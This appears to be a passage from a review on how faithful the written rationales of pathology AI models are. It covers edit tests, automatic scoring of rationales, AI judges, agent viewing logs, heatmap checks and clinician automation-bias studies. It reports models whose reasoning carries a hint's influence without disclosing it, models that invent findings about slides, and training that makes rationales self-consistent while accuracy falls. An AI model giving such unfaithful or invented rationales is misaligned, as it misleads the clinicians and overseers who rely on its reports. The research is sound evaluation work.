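A model can follow its rationale closely even when the rationale is false. The team built a step to check the original rationales against the images but did not run it, so the scores don't measure whether those rationales are grounded in the images. With re-prompting, the edits changed MedGemma's answers to 172 of the 374 yes-or-no questions it had answered correctly, even though the model still had the image, which contradicted the edits. The test classes a model as decoupled if it sticks to the image and rejects a false statement, though a hospital might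 well prefer such a model.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See, Measure, and Reason*, show the same gap between consistency and truth on tissue images. They asked models 759 questions about the cells in pathology patches, such as which of several regions has the most lymphocytes, and had the models state their counts before answering. Even when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly, 68% of its counts on average were wrong by more than one cell or 10%, whichever was larger. For GPT-5.5 the figure was 76%. The team then trained a smaller model, rewarding it only for answers that agreed with its own counts. Agreement rose from 94% to 98%, but accuracy fell from 70% to 69% and the share of accurate counts from 44% to 41%. A developer who trained a model to pass CoT-Mediate might get a similar result.

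A high score also doesn't prove that the original rationale caused the original answer. Let $Y(v, r)$ be the answer a model gives to image $v$ with rationale $r$ in place, and let $r_v$ be the rationale it wrote for that image. The test compares

$$Y(v, r_v) \quad \text{with} \quad Y(v, r'),$$

where $r'$ is the edited version. If the two differ as predicted, the text is able to change the answer. The model might still have reached the first answer without any text. CoT-Mediate includes that condition, and the result is telling. When the models saw only the image and the question, LLaVA-Med gave the same answer as with its original rationale on 89.5% of the eligible items, and MedGemma on 82.0%. Most of the original answers therefore did not need the rationale, though a false one could often overturn them.

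Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue more generally that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Such consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the computation behind the answer may differ from the one behind the explanation. When they ran several such tests on the same 11 language models, the tests gave conflicting results. Their objection is weaker against prefix-forcing, where the rationale is an input to the answer and the experiment establishes that it has an effect. But it still applies to the inference that, because the text affects the answer, it describes what produced the answer.

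That step can fail even when the text has a large effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model exam questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, then selected reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They added this reasoning, a sentence at a time, to a prompt that had no hint. The more of it the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, so the reasoning carried the hint's influence without disclosing it. A request form marked "suspected carcinoma" could bias a description of tissue in the same way. The description would then drive the diagnosis and pass an edit test without mentioning the form.

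Edits can also understate the effect of a rationale. Macar and colleagues compared sentences inserted by hand, or taken from other reasoning, with sentences the model produced when repeatedly sampled at the same point. The inserted sentences had small and unstable effects on the model's decision, partly because the model ignored or soon overrode them. The model's own alternatives had much larger effects. The scenarios involved blackmail and whistleblowing, not medicine, but GPT-4o-mini's edits also come from outside the model being tested, so they may understate effects in the same way.

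### Small models and short rationales

LLaVA-Med's rationales averaged 10.7 words and MedGemma's 29.5. LLaVA-Med wrote plain prose instead of the requested format, and the team separated the answer from the text. If a reply opened with the answer, prefix-forcing reverses the original order by putting the rationale first. LLaVA-Med was right on only 57.2% of the yes-or-no questions, so many of the answers studied were close to guesses.

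Current models write far more before they answer, and they can notice a mistake as they reason. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that text models often recovered from inserted errors but reasoned for longer. CoT-Mediate doesn't allow this recovery because the model may write only the answer after the edit. The paraphrase control would also need rethinking, because a paraphrase isn't always neutral. In that study, paraphrased reasoning made most models cut the rest of their reasoning by about 60% and made them less robust.

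No expert checked the edits or the implied answers. One of the program's filters also worked against small edits. It was meant to reject an edited text if the words it shared with the original made up 75% or more of the distinct words in the two texts combined. Changing one word in a sentence of ten different words leaves nine shared words out of eleven, or 82%, so the filter would reject even that edit. The average overlap was 76% for LLaVA-Med and 86% for MedGemma, which means many edits above the limit got through, but the filter still favored larger changes in a test that is supposed to change one thing.

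### Looking for the test on tissue

Nobody seems to have published the same experiment on the rationales of a cancer pathology model. The closest later work is *Med-Agentic* (2026), which tested edits to a model's reasoning on 6,033 medical image cases in November 2026. The researchers changed one segment of the reasoning, kept the rest, the image and the question fixed, and had the model regenerate only its answer. Changing only the formatting marks around a segment altered 3.2% of the answers. Deleting an irrelevant segment altered 4.6%, and deleting a relevant one of the same length altered 13.4%. Replacing an observation with a contradictory one had the strongest effect.

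Deleting an irrelevant segment is the control that CoT-Mediate lacks. Subtracting its effect leaves about 9 points due to the content of the relevant segment. This effect is modest, but as with Afolabi and colleagues' exam questions, other reasons may still support the model's answer after one is deleted, and here the model also still has the image.

Concept bottlenecks, the design that GleasonXAI resembles, have allowed such tests for years. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes how a radiologist who disagrees with a predicted concept can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes. In one of the paper's models, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the errors, so the predicted concepts had been carrying information other than what they were named for. In a recent medical version, *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via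 Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), setting the high-scoring concepts to zero lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 56.4%. The same logic applies to free text, although it is harder to edit cleanly than a list of scores.

### An edit test for systems that describe first

RECAP-PATH would be a good system to test. Its model first describes a patch, then diagnoses it from the image and the description together. Because the description enters the second step as ordinary prompt text, a tester can insert an edited version exactly as the system inserts the original, without having to choose between re-prompting and prefix-forcing. The test would also work with commercial models.

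For example, a patch of DCIS might come with a description of tumor cells that stay within a smooth-edged duct. The tester keeps the image and the diagnostic prompt fixed and changes only the description.

| Description in the second step | Expected if the description decides | Expected if the image decides |
|---|---|---|
| Original | DCIS | DCIS |
| Reworded, same findings | DCIS | DCIS |
| Edited: nuclear grade changed from high to intermediate | DCIS | DCIS |
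| Edited: tumor cells now extend into the stroma | Invasive carcinoma | DCIS |
| Deleted: sentence on the duct and stroma removed | Less stable, more errors | DCIS |
| Deleted: whole description removed | Same accuracy as with the image alone | DCIS |
| Swapped: from another DCIS patch | DCIS | DCIS |
| Swapped: from an invasive carcinoma | Invasive carcinoma | DCIS |

Changing the nuclear grade is the control for irrelevant edits, because both DCIS and invasive carcinoma can have nuclei of either grade. In the earlier notation, swapping descriptions compares $Y(v, r_v)$ with $Y(v, r_w)$, where $r_w$ is the model's description of a different patch $w$. Because the model generated both descriptions, this comparison shows how much the differences between them affect its diagnoses, which the edits cannot show.

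There is some reason to expect that the text would often outweigh the image. Aubreville and colleagues tested two AI agents that differed widely in how well they read slides, but both did much better, and equally well, when working from pathologists' written descriptions. In RECAP-PATH the image is present too, so the text should have less influence.

Suppose the stromal edit changes the diagnosis on 75 of 150 patches and the nuclear edit changes it on 9. The decisive finding then accounts for a changed diagnosis on about 44% of the patches (50% minus 6%), give or take 9 points. An auditor could fairly say that the description affects the diagnosis, but that on half of the patches the diagnosis stayed the same when the one finding that separates the two diseases was edited.

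The tester would have to deal separately with any conclusion in the description, such as "consistent with DCIS", because the model could copy it. The tester should run the test first with the conclusion removed, and then with a conclusion that contradicts the findings. If the diagnosis matches the conclusion regardless of the findings, the second step is not using the findings.

Because several findings may support the same diagnosis, the tester should change them one at a time and then all together. A pathologist should write the edits and the diagnosis each one implies, since a language model could easily mistake the loss of the myoepithelial layer for proof of invasion.

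The design of Hong and colleagues' system also happens to answer the objection about foreign text. Only the descriptions involve randomness, so a tester could have the system describe the same patch 50 times and pass each description to the second step with the same image. Any difference between the labels would then have to come from the descriptions, all of which the model wrote itself. If the labels never differ although some descriptions report invasion and others don't, the second step is ignoring that finding. If the labels do differ, the tester can see which findings go with which label and use single edits to check whether those findings are responsible.

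The image's influence on the description still needs a separate test. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* reports that most of the slide models it examined gave the same prediction for a blank image, a whole slide and the marked tumor region. A system like that could write a stock description, follow every edit to it and pass the test without using the tissue. Running the first step on a blank patch, and on patches with the other diagnosis, would show whether the description depends on the image.

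## Automatic checks of explanations against the slide

A laboratory that ran a model on all its slides would produce far more rationales than its pathologists could read. Several projects therefore check rationales with software. The software compares each rationale with, for example, the image, a reference text or a set of measurements, and can catch only the errors that this comparison reveals.

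### How PathGLS scores a report

*PathGLS* (Chen, Meng and Su, 2026) describes a program that scores a pathology report without comparing it to a correct report. The program calculates separate scores for grounding, logic and stability.

For grounding, the program cuts the image into $N$ patches and extracts $M$ medical terms from the report. PLIP, an encoder that learned from pathology images and text on Twitter, converts each patch and each term into a list of numbers, $v_i$ and $t_j$. The product of two lists is high when the term suits the patch. The program finds the best patch for each term and averages the results:

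$$S_g = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_{1 \le i \le N} v_i^{\top} t_j.$$

For logic, the program pairs the findings in the report with the diagnosis, and a language model estimates the probability that the two contradict each other. The score uses only the $K$ most contradictory pairs:

$$S_\ell = 1 - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{(k)},$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest probability. An average over all pairs could hide one serious contradiction among many harmless statements. If one pair out of 20 has a probability of 0.9 and the rest have 0.05, averaging all 20 gives a logic score of 0.91, but averaging the worst two gives 0.53.

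The stability check compares the model's original report with two new ones, one written after a change to the stain colors and one written with a false clinical history in the prompt. The program rates how much each new report differs in meaning from the original, from 0 to 1, and subtracts the average difference from 1.

Grounding counts for 40% of the total, and logic and stability for 30% each. On patches from the public collection Quilt-1M, for example, the medical model LLaVA-Med scored 0.38 for grounding, 0.96 for logic and 0.30 for stability, for a total of 0.53. Its reports almost never contradicted themselves, but they matched the images poorly and changed a lot when the stain or the history changed.

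### Agreement with a ranking of errors

Chen and colleagues first tested the program by adding errors to correct captions. False visual details lowered the grounding score from 0.77 to 0.46, a drop of 40%, and reversed logic lowered the logic score from 0.91 to 0.67. BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, fell by only 2% when the captions contained false details.

The comparison with BERTScore somewhat overstates PathGLS's advantage, because the 40% drop is for grounding alone. Grounding and logic combined, at their usual weights, fell by about 26%. RadGraph, an older measure that compares the medical terms in two reports, fell by 39%, but it needs a correct report to compare with.

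Some of the false details were also very easy to catch. One published example of a spoiled caption describes the outer layer of the skin as violet glass and mentions "jagged obsidian towers", which no patch of skin will match. Pathology models rarely make such mistakes. They are more likely to report frequent mitoses where there are few, and PLIP may not be able to tell a dividing cell from a dying one.

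The main validation used Spearman's correlation to compare PathGLS with a ranking of errors by clinical seriousness. The correlation is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. PathGLS reached 0.71, and Gemini 3.0 Pro, acting as a judge, reached 0.39. Gemini's scores also varied when it judged the same report again.

PathGLS also kept most of its advantage when the team removed any one of its parts. The correlation fell by 20% without logic, 14% without grounding and 6% without stability, so even the weakest version stayed well above 0.39.

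The 0.71 is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues call the ranking "expert-defined" in one place and "predefined" in another, and they don't report how many experts took part or how they ranked the errors. Pathologists often disagree about the quality of reasoning, so one expert's ranking would be a much weaker standard than a panel's. If the ranking covers broad kinds of error, with intact reports at the top, a program could also do well by separating good reports from badly damaged ones. That would be useful, but an auditor needs to find the wrong report among several that all look reasonable.

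### What PathGLS can miss

The grounding formula checks terms one at a time. If a patch shows DCIS but the report describes tumor cells that have entered the stroma, both terms match well because the patch contains tumor cells and stroma. Only the relation between them is false, and that relation distinguishes invasive carcinoma from DCIS.

The check also does not penalize omissions. If a report never mentions an area of invasion, the program has no term to look up. Correct negative findings, however, might be penalized. The published formula has no way to handle the word "no", so if a report correctly states that there is no necrosis, the program would presumably look for the patch that best matches necrosis and might penalize the report when it doesn't find one.

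Scores for patches and whole slides aren't comparable either. A whole slide has more patches, and adding patches can raise a term's best match but never lower it. LLaVA-Med's grounding score was 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of patches but 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of slides. MedGemma's did not rise in the same way, so the number of patches can't be the only influence on the score.

A model can also earn the logic and stability points without reading the tissue. GPT-5 invented a description of kidney cortex for a slide that didn't exist, and the description was perfectly consistent with its diagnosis. A model that wrote the same report for every slide would have a perfect stability score. Only the grounding score, which counts for 40% of the total, would reveal the problem.

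Stability comes closest to testing causal faithfulness, because the program changes the input and measures how the output changes. A large change after the false history shows that the history influenced the report. But the program doesn't check whether the report mentions the history, so a model whose report gave the history as the reason for the change would get the same low score as one whose report left it out.

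Chen and colleagues suggest using the total to decide whether a hospital should use a report, send it to a person or reject it. They don't report how many wrong diagnoses would pass at a given threshold. A model could mistake an invasive tumor for DCIS because the two look alike, and its report could still name only features visible on the slide, with consistent reasoning and stable wording.

### Language models as judges

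Gemini judged the reports in that study without a correct explanation to compare them with, but developers often supply one. *PathReasoner-R1* includes the full prompt for such a judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which receives no image. It compares the rationale under test with what the prompt calls the "gold-standard explanation provided by an expert pathologist". The judge must give a 5 if the two are nearly identical and follow "a similar reasoning flow", a 3 if the rationale misses or misrepresents key features, and a 1 if it contains hallucinations or fails to reflect the expert's reasoning.

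GPT-4o wrote the references. It extracted findings and diagnoses from the pathology reports that accompany slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas. A program then searched a database of 7,405 medical concepts for the shortest chains of facts linking the findings to the diagnosis, and GPT-4o turned those chains into prose. GPT-4o also did the quality control, for example by discarding questions that it could answer without the slide. Pathologists wrote the original reports, but the published procedure doesn't include a step where a pathologist writes or checks the reasoning.

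The shortest chain is only one of several good arguments for a diagnosis. Suppose the reference gives a breast tumor three points each for glands, nuclei and mitoses, which makes it grade III. A second rationale gives the same points for glands and nuclei but includes only the first eight mitoses, because two points for mitoses already bring the total to 8, which is grade III. Both rationales are correct, and the second takes less work. But it omits one of the reference's findings and reaches the grade by a different route, so under this prompt it should get a 4 at best, and a strict judge might give it a 3.

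A rationale can also lose marks for being more careful than the reference. Pervez and Khan's cases show that comedo necrosis doesn't confirm high-grade DCIS, since invasive carcinoma can have the same necrosis. Yet one of the published sample references states that it "confirms the presence of high-grade DCIS". A rationale that included this caveat and a request for a myoepithelial stain would correct the reference's error, but would match its text less closely.

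The references also include information from pathology reports that the slide doesn't show. Doctors write these reports about everything the surgeon removed, which may fill dozens of slides. In one example, the trained model listed 27 negative lymph nodes, clear surgical margins and an unremarkable appendix among its observations, although it had received only one slide of a colon tumor. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, got the grade of the same tumor wrong but correctly wrote that the stage could not be determined from the image alone. A judge with a reference that included the stage would have reason to mark it down for not giving one.

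Qwen3-Max also rated the logic and clarity of each rationale without comparing it to a reference. The trained model averaged 4.87 out of 5 on this scale but only 2.54 for how well its rationales matched the references. The low match score presumably reflects some real errors, since a rationale can be clear and wrong, but it also reflects differences in reasoning steps and wording. The average doesn't show how much each contributes.

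The references can still be useful for training. When the developers rewarded the model for naming the same medical concepts as the reference, its accuracy on a separate set of slide questions rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. But an audit that uses the references as its standard measures how closely a model's argument resembles GPT-4o's.

### Records of where an agent looked

A reader can check a finding more easily if the rationale gives its location on the slide. Some systems can supply the location because they examine a slide as a person would, starting with an overview and zooming in. *Evidence-based diagnostic reasoning with multi-agent copilot for human pathology* (Chen, Weishaupt et al., 2025) describes one such system, SlideSeek. Its supervisor, OpenAI's o1, plans the search and sends other models to particular coordinates. These models request regions from a slide viewer and get descriptions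 of them from PathChat+, the successor to PathChat. The supervisor then selects up to ten regions, PathChat+ makes the diagnosis from those, and a separate agent writes a report that links each finding to a region.

GIANT, the system whose reasoning traces sometimes reinterpreted findings to fit an early diagnosis, is simpler because one model does everything, according to *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models*. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and gives the position and size of the next region, which the software adds to the conversation. After at most 20 steps, the model answers from everything it has collected. With GPT-5, GIANT scored 32.3% when choosing among 30 cancer types, where guessing would give about 3%.

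The record of regions is reliable because ordinary software produces it. The viewer cuts out the requested pixels and sends them to the model, so the log shows exactly what the model received and at what magnification. An auditor can therefore reject some statements outright, such as a description of the chromatin in a region that the model received only at low magnification, where that detail isn't visible.

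The log is especially useful for checking claims that something is absent. SlideSeek opened an average of 47.4 regions per slide, only 11.9 of them at high magnification. The tissue on one of these slides would fill about 1,020 large fields at 20-fold magnification. If SlideSeek reports no mitoses after such a search, that finding applies only to the dozen or so regions it viewed at high magnification.

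But opening a region doesn't mean that the model used it. PathChat+ might base its diagnosis on two of the ten regions, or mostly on the organ and the patient's sex, which it also receives. The log would be the same in each case. A separate agent, not PathChat+, explains the diagnosis in SlideSeek's report, so the report can also point to regions that support the diagnosis without showing that PathChat+ relied on them.

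SlideSeek's design makes this fairly easy to test. An auditor could remove one of the ten regions, or replace it with a similar region from another patient, and ask PathChat+ again. If the diagnosis stays the same after every region cited in the report is removed, the report has probably missed what mattered, though other regions may show the same thing.

SlideSeek's confidence ratings for its diagnoses would be a weak safeguard. Chen and colleagues report 82.7% accuracy on the 127 slides rated high-confidence and 65.2% on the other 23. That works out to 30 errors, 22 of them on high-confidence slides.

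### Testing heatmaps by covering the image

A heatmap colors the parts of an image to which a model gave the most weight, so it seems to fill the gap in the log. PathBind's attention maps overlapped poorly with the structures that pathologists had boxed, but that alone doesn't show that the maps are wrong, because the model may have used something outside the boxes. A tester therefore has to check both whether the map falls on the finding and whether covering the highlighted area changes the model's answer.

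Sadanandan and Behzadan applied both tests to chest X-rays in July 2026. They examined Qwen3-VL-8B, three versions of MedGemma, and two models specialized in X-rays, LLaVA-Rad and CheXagent. Each failed at least one test.

The overlap test used 637 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. The original MedGemma placed 3.7% of its attention inside the correct box. When the researchers shifted the box or moved it at random, the misplaced box contained between 4.2% and 5.2% of the attention. The brightest areas of the attention map were therefore not a useful guide to where the finding was.

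For the second test, the researchers covered the image one square at a time, usually in a 16 by 16 grid, and recorded how much each square changed the model's preference for its answer. They then correlated these effects with the attention map. The correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17 for the three main versions of MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, so the maps were nearly unrelated to the squares' effects on the model's preference. On a second set of X-rays, the correlations for MedGemma were 0.05 to 0.06.

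LLaVA-Rad had a better correlation, 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so it used the image very little. CheXagent's attention isn't accessible, so the researchers only covered the boxed finding and compared the effect with that of covering an equally large area elsewhere. Covering the finding had a clear effect on one dataset, but on another the effect was indistinguishable from chance.

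Two conventional X-ray classifiers served as controls to show that a good map could pass, but this evidence is less convincing than the paper suggests. When radiologists had traced the exact outline of each finding, the brightest point of one classifier's map fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time. The figure was 39.7% for a fine-tuned MedGemma, using a method that also accounts for how attention affects the answer. The overlap results therefore depend a good deal on the method and the dataset, and the covering test is the better reason to distrust the maps.

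Covering one square at a time has the same weakness as deleting one phrase at a time from an exam question. If a finding extends over ten squares, the model may still recognize it from the other nine. The problem would be worse in tissue, where a patch can contain hundreds of abnormal nuclei and hiding a few would change little.

Schirris and colleagues argue that an explanation has to be a statement in words that predicts what the model will do, and that a heatmap is only a measurement. They tested explanations of their colorectal cancer program automatically. GPT-4o described 132 patches, received a proposed explanation and used it to predict whether the program would score each patch as high or low risk. They scored these predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

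A detailed explanation and a crude one, that tumor cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, both scored 0.62. A nonsense explanation about cows and camels scored 0.55, and the crude explanation reversed scored 0.38. The scores distinguished a sensible explanation from a backward one, but not a detailed explanation from a single sentence. The method also tests a general account of how a program behaves, whereas a rationale concerns one case.

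### Checking each measurement

The newest projects have models give their evidence as numbers that a program can check against known values. The September 2026 study of cell counts by Zhang and colleagues took its known values from five public datasets that mark the position and type of every relevant nucleus. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly even though it had counted 12 lymphocytes where there were 7.

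The team trained ASPECT, a model with 8 billion parameters, to predict cell counts and to reproduce the features that specialized pathology encoders extract from the image. ASPECT answered 75% of the questions correctly, compared with 63% for Gemini. Even when the answers were correct, 49% of ASPECT's counts and 68% of Gemini's were wrong.

ASPECT's training experiments show why a developer can't rely on accuracy to improve the evidence. When the team left out the training on counts, accuracy rose from 70% to 72%, but the share of correct counts fell from 44% to 36%. Further training that rewarded only correct answers also raised accuracy to 72% and made the counts marginally worse. Many of the questions ask which region has more cells of some type, and a model can answer these correctly even when it miscounts the cells in both regions.

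In November, Duan, Geng and colleagues (2026) went further in *Beyond Final Answers* with HERMES, a 4-billion-parameter model. It receives an H&E image and an immunofluorescence image of the same piece of colorectal cancer. In the immunofluorescence image, glowing antibodies mark particular proteins and so identify cell types that look alike in H&E. Because both images show the same cells, the team could calculate the true value of every number in the rationale without asking a pathologist to count.

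HERMES answers four kinds of question, such as how densely CD8 T cells, a type of immune cell that can kill tumor cells, fill the stroma. It has to work in fixed steps. In one example it states that stroma covers 29% of the field and contains 12 CD8 T cells. The field measures 0.0125 mm², so the density should be

$$\frac{12}{0.29 \times 0.0125} \approx 3{,}310 \text{ cells per mm}^2.$$

HERMES answered 3,307, and the true value was 3,322. A reader can check each step separately and see where a wrong answer went wrong.

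HERMES answered 84.5% of 1,000 questions correctly, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the 12 other models, answered 74.7%. HERMES also got 66.2% of the intermediate quantities that the questions required right, while Gemma-4-31B, the best open model in the comparison, got 16.4%. Much of that difference arose because Gemma stated only 35.8% of the quantities, and the team counted the missing ones as wrong. About 46% of the quantities that Gemma did state were right, so HERMES was still better, but by a much smaller margin.

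Duan and colleagues trained HERMES with rewards for each correct quantity and for the correct answer. Without the reward for quantities, the model's accuracy was 80.0%, but only 37.2% of its quantities were right, a smaller share than before this stage of training. As with ASPECT, training for the answer alone did not keep the reasons from getting worse. On questions about dividing cells, the model trained this way nearly always switched to counting every nucleus in the fluorescence image, although the rules required counting only those in the tumor.

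In an edit test, the team also changed the decisive number in the rationale, for example by tripling the count of T cells, and had the model continue from there. The answer changed as expected in all 885 questions, compared with a best rate of 73.5% in CoT-Mediate. HERMES has an easier last step, since it only has to do arithmetic with numbers it has just written, but for that step the rationale is as close to causally faithful as any in the published tests.

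To test where the numbers come from, the team edited the image. When they erased three T cells from the fluorescence image, the stated count fell in 89.7% of cases. When they made similar edits in places without T cells, the count still fell in 13.0%. The count therefore depends on the image, although the size of the change was right in only 65.3% of cases. How the model recognizes a T cell remains unknown, as it does for the features in GleasonXAI.

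HERMES also answered correctly more often when its steps were correct. It was right on 90.7% of the 236 questions for which all four quantities were correct, and on 45.2% of the 31 for which none were. Errors in the quantities would therefore be a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, but a hospital could detect them only if it knew the true quantities.

The main test set came from five patients. HERMES kept its lead on two outside collections, scoring 76.4% against Gemini's 67.3% on colorectal cancer and 76.7% against 72.5% on head and neck cancer. However, the tasks are measurements, whereas a diagnosis such as DCIS depends on judgments about shape and arrangement that are harder to express as four numbers.

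Some of those judgments could still be checked the same way. Staining a section for phosphohistone H3 would give a true count of dividing cells, and a myoepithelial stain would show whether the rim around a duct is complete. A laboratory could use such sections to measure how often a model's statements are false before using the model. For a new patient with only an H&E slide, the laboratory would know that error rate but not whether a particular statement was false.

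## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong model

When a new patient has only an H&E slide, the pathologist who reads the model's diagnosis and reasons is the last check on the model. The reasons help only if the pathologist makes better decisions with them than without them, and their effect can depend on whether the model's diagnosis is right or wrong. Most experiments on this question come from radiology, dermatology and general medicine, and few come from pathology.

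### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 200 wrong. Pathologists who see only its diagnoses reach the right answer for 85% of the patients the model got right and 50% of those it got wrong. A persuasive explanation makes the pathologists follow the model more often, which raises the first figure to 93% and lowers the second to 35%.

| What the pathologists see | Right answers when the model is right | Right answers when the model is wrong | All right answers |
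|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 680 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 780 (78.0%) |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 744 of 800 | 70 of 200 | 814 (81.4%) |

This explanation would look like a success in a study that reported only the average, even though the pathologists miss 130 of the model's errors with the explanation, up from 100 without it.

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, and let $\Delta r$ and $\Delta w$ be the changes in the readers' accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong. The average then changes by

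$$\Delta A = a\,\Delta r + (1 - a)\,\Delta w.$$

In the example, the explanation raises the average by 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 15 = 3.4 points. The more accurate the model, the less its errors lower the average. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same explanation would raise the average by 6.9 points. At a hospital where unfamiliar stains cut the model's accuracy to 60%, the explanation would lower the average by 1.2 points.

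Some studies can't detect whether explanations make clinicians worse at catching a model's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation its authors acknowledge. Other studies focus on trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations in text and marked image regions significantly raised dermatologists' trust in the system. But if trust rises equally for right and wrong diagnoses, dermatologists will catch fewer errors.

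### 457 clinicians and a biased model

The best-known test of both effects is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomized study in hospital medicine. Regulatory guidance had called for AI models to provide explanations, and the study tested whether these would keep a bad model from misleading clinicians. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

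Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of those six patients, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations therefore recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and that difference was not statistically significant (95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The study doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would recover less than two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

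Based on these results, without explanations, the biased model would cancel the benefit of the good one if it supplied about 20% of the predictions (2.9/(2.9 + 11.3)). With explanations, the figure is about 33%, though the difference may well be due to chance.

Other work on image-based explanations also found little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

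### Pathologists who follow wrong advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report the most informative experiment on cancer slides in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 H&E patches of breast and colorectal cancer. Laboratories need this figure for genetic testing. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumor cells and can miss a mutation in a sample with fewer.

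The experts first made their estimates alone. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from an AI program that detects and counts cells. The program was highly accurate on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts judged half of the patches under a ten-second countdown.

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. But at the 25% threshold, its advice led to more new errors than corrections. Experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of the 560 aided estimates, correcting an error in 29 and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

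Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, counting the 38 harmful changes against all 560 estimates. But such a change can happen only when the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. If, for example, the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 patches, at most 140 estimates were at risk, and the rate among those was at least 27%. The AI may not have caused all 38 changes, however, because an expert's estimate can change over two weeks without any advice, and the study had no second unaided round for comparison.

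Harmful changes were as frequent with the countdown as without it, with 19 in each condition. Their average error was larger under the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but 38 cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The full set of estimates gives stronger evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. The team modeled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's own earlier figure and the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, nearly as high as the expert's.

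Such averaging can push an estimate over the threshold. If an expert correctly estimates that a patch contains 20% tumor cells and the AI estimates 40%, averaging the two gives 30%. The laboratory might then sequence a sample with too few tumor cells and wrongly report that it has no mutation. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more.

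The AI's estimate always came with outlines of the detected cells and example images meant to explain its reasoning. The experts could therefore check at least part of its count, but they still made the 38 harmful changes. Because no group saw the estimate without these explanations, the experiment can't show whether the explanations prevented or caused mistakes. The team suspects that the example images may have increased the experts' trust. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), an earlier paper from the same team, examined the related danger that a wrong AI estimate will confirm an expert's own wrong estimate. An explanation may be least useful in that case, because the expert has no disagreement with the AI to resolve.

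None of these explanations was a written rationale. TeamPath, a pathology model that its developers describe as a copilot for pathologists, does write out its reasoning. In Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), *TeamPath*, pathologists answered 50 questions about tissue images and wrote down their reasons. OpenAI's o4-mini then checked the answers, and TeamPath corrected those that o4-mini judged to be wrong. Accuracy rose significantly, but no pathologist saw a correction and decided whether to accept it. The experiment therefore measured how well software can edit pathologists' answers, not how well pathologists can catch the software's errors.

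Three pathologists also rated TeamPath's reasoning against that of a high-scoring colleague. The ratings were similar on most criteria, which suggests that TeamPath's reasoning is plausible. The developers admit that this reasoning sometimes leads to a wrong answer, and say that physicians could identify these errors, but they did not test whether physicians can.

### Written explanations of wrong advice

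In an early study, *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), three doctors agreed with diagnoses significantly more often after reading a language model's explanations of them, although the model's output contained potential errors at rates from 5% to 30%. This hints at a problem with written explanations, since more agreement is an improvement only when the diagnosis is right.

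Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, used chest X-rays to measure whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who were trained to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images, and for each image an AI model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia. The suggestion came alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation or with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. The model wrote its explanation after choosing the finding, in language it had learned from radiology reports.

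Average accuracy across all the images was similar for the four formats. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. A 6.2-point loss on 30% of the images doesn't show in the average if accuracy on the other 70% rises by 2.7 points.

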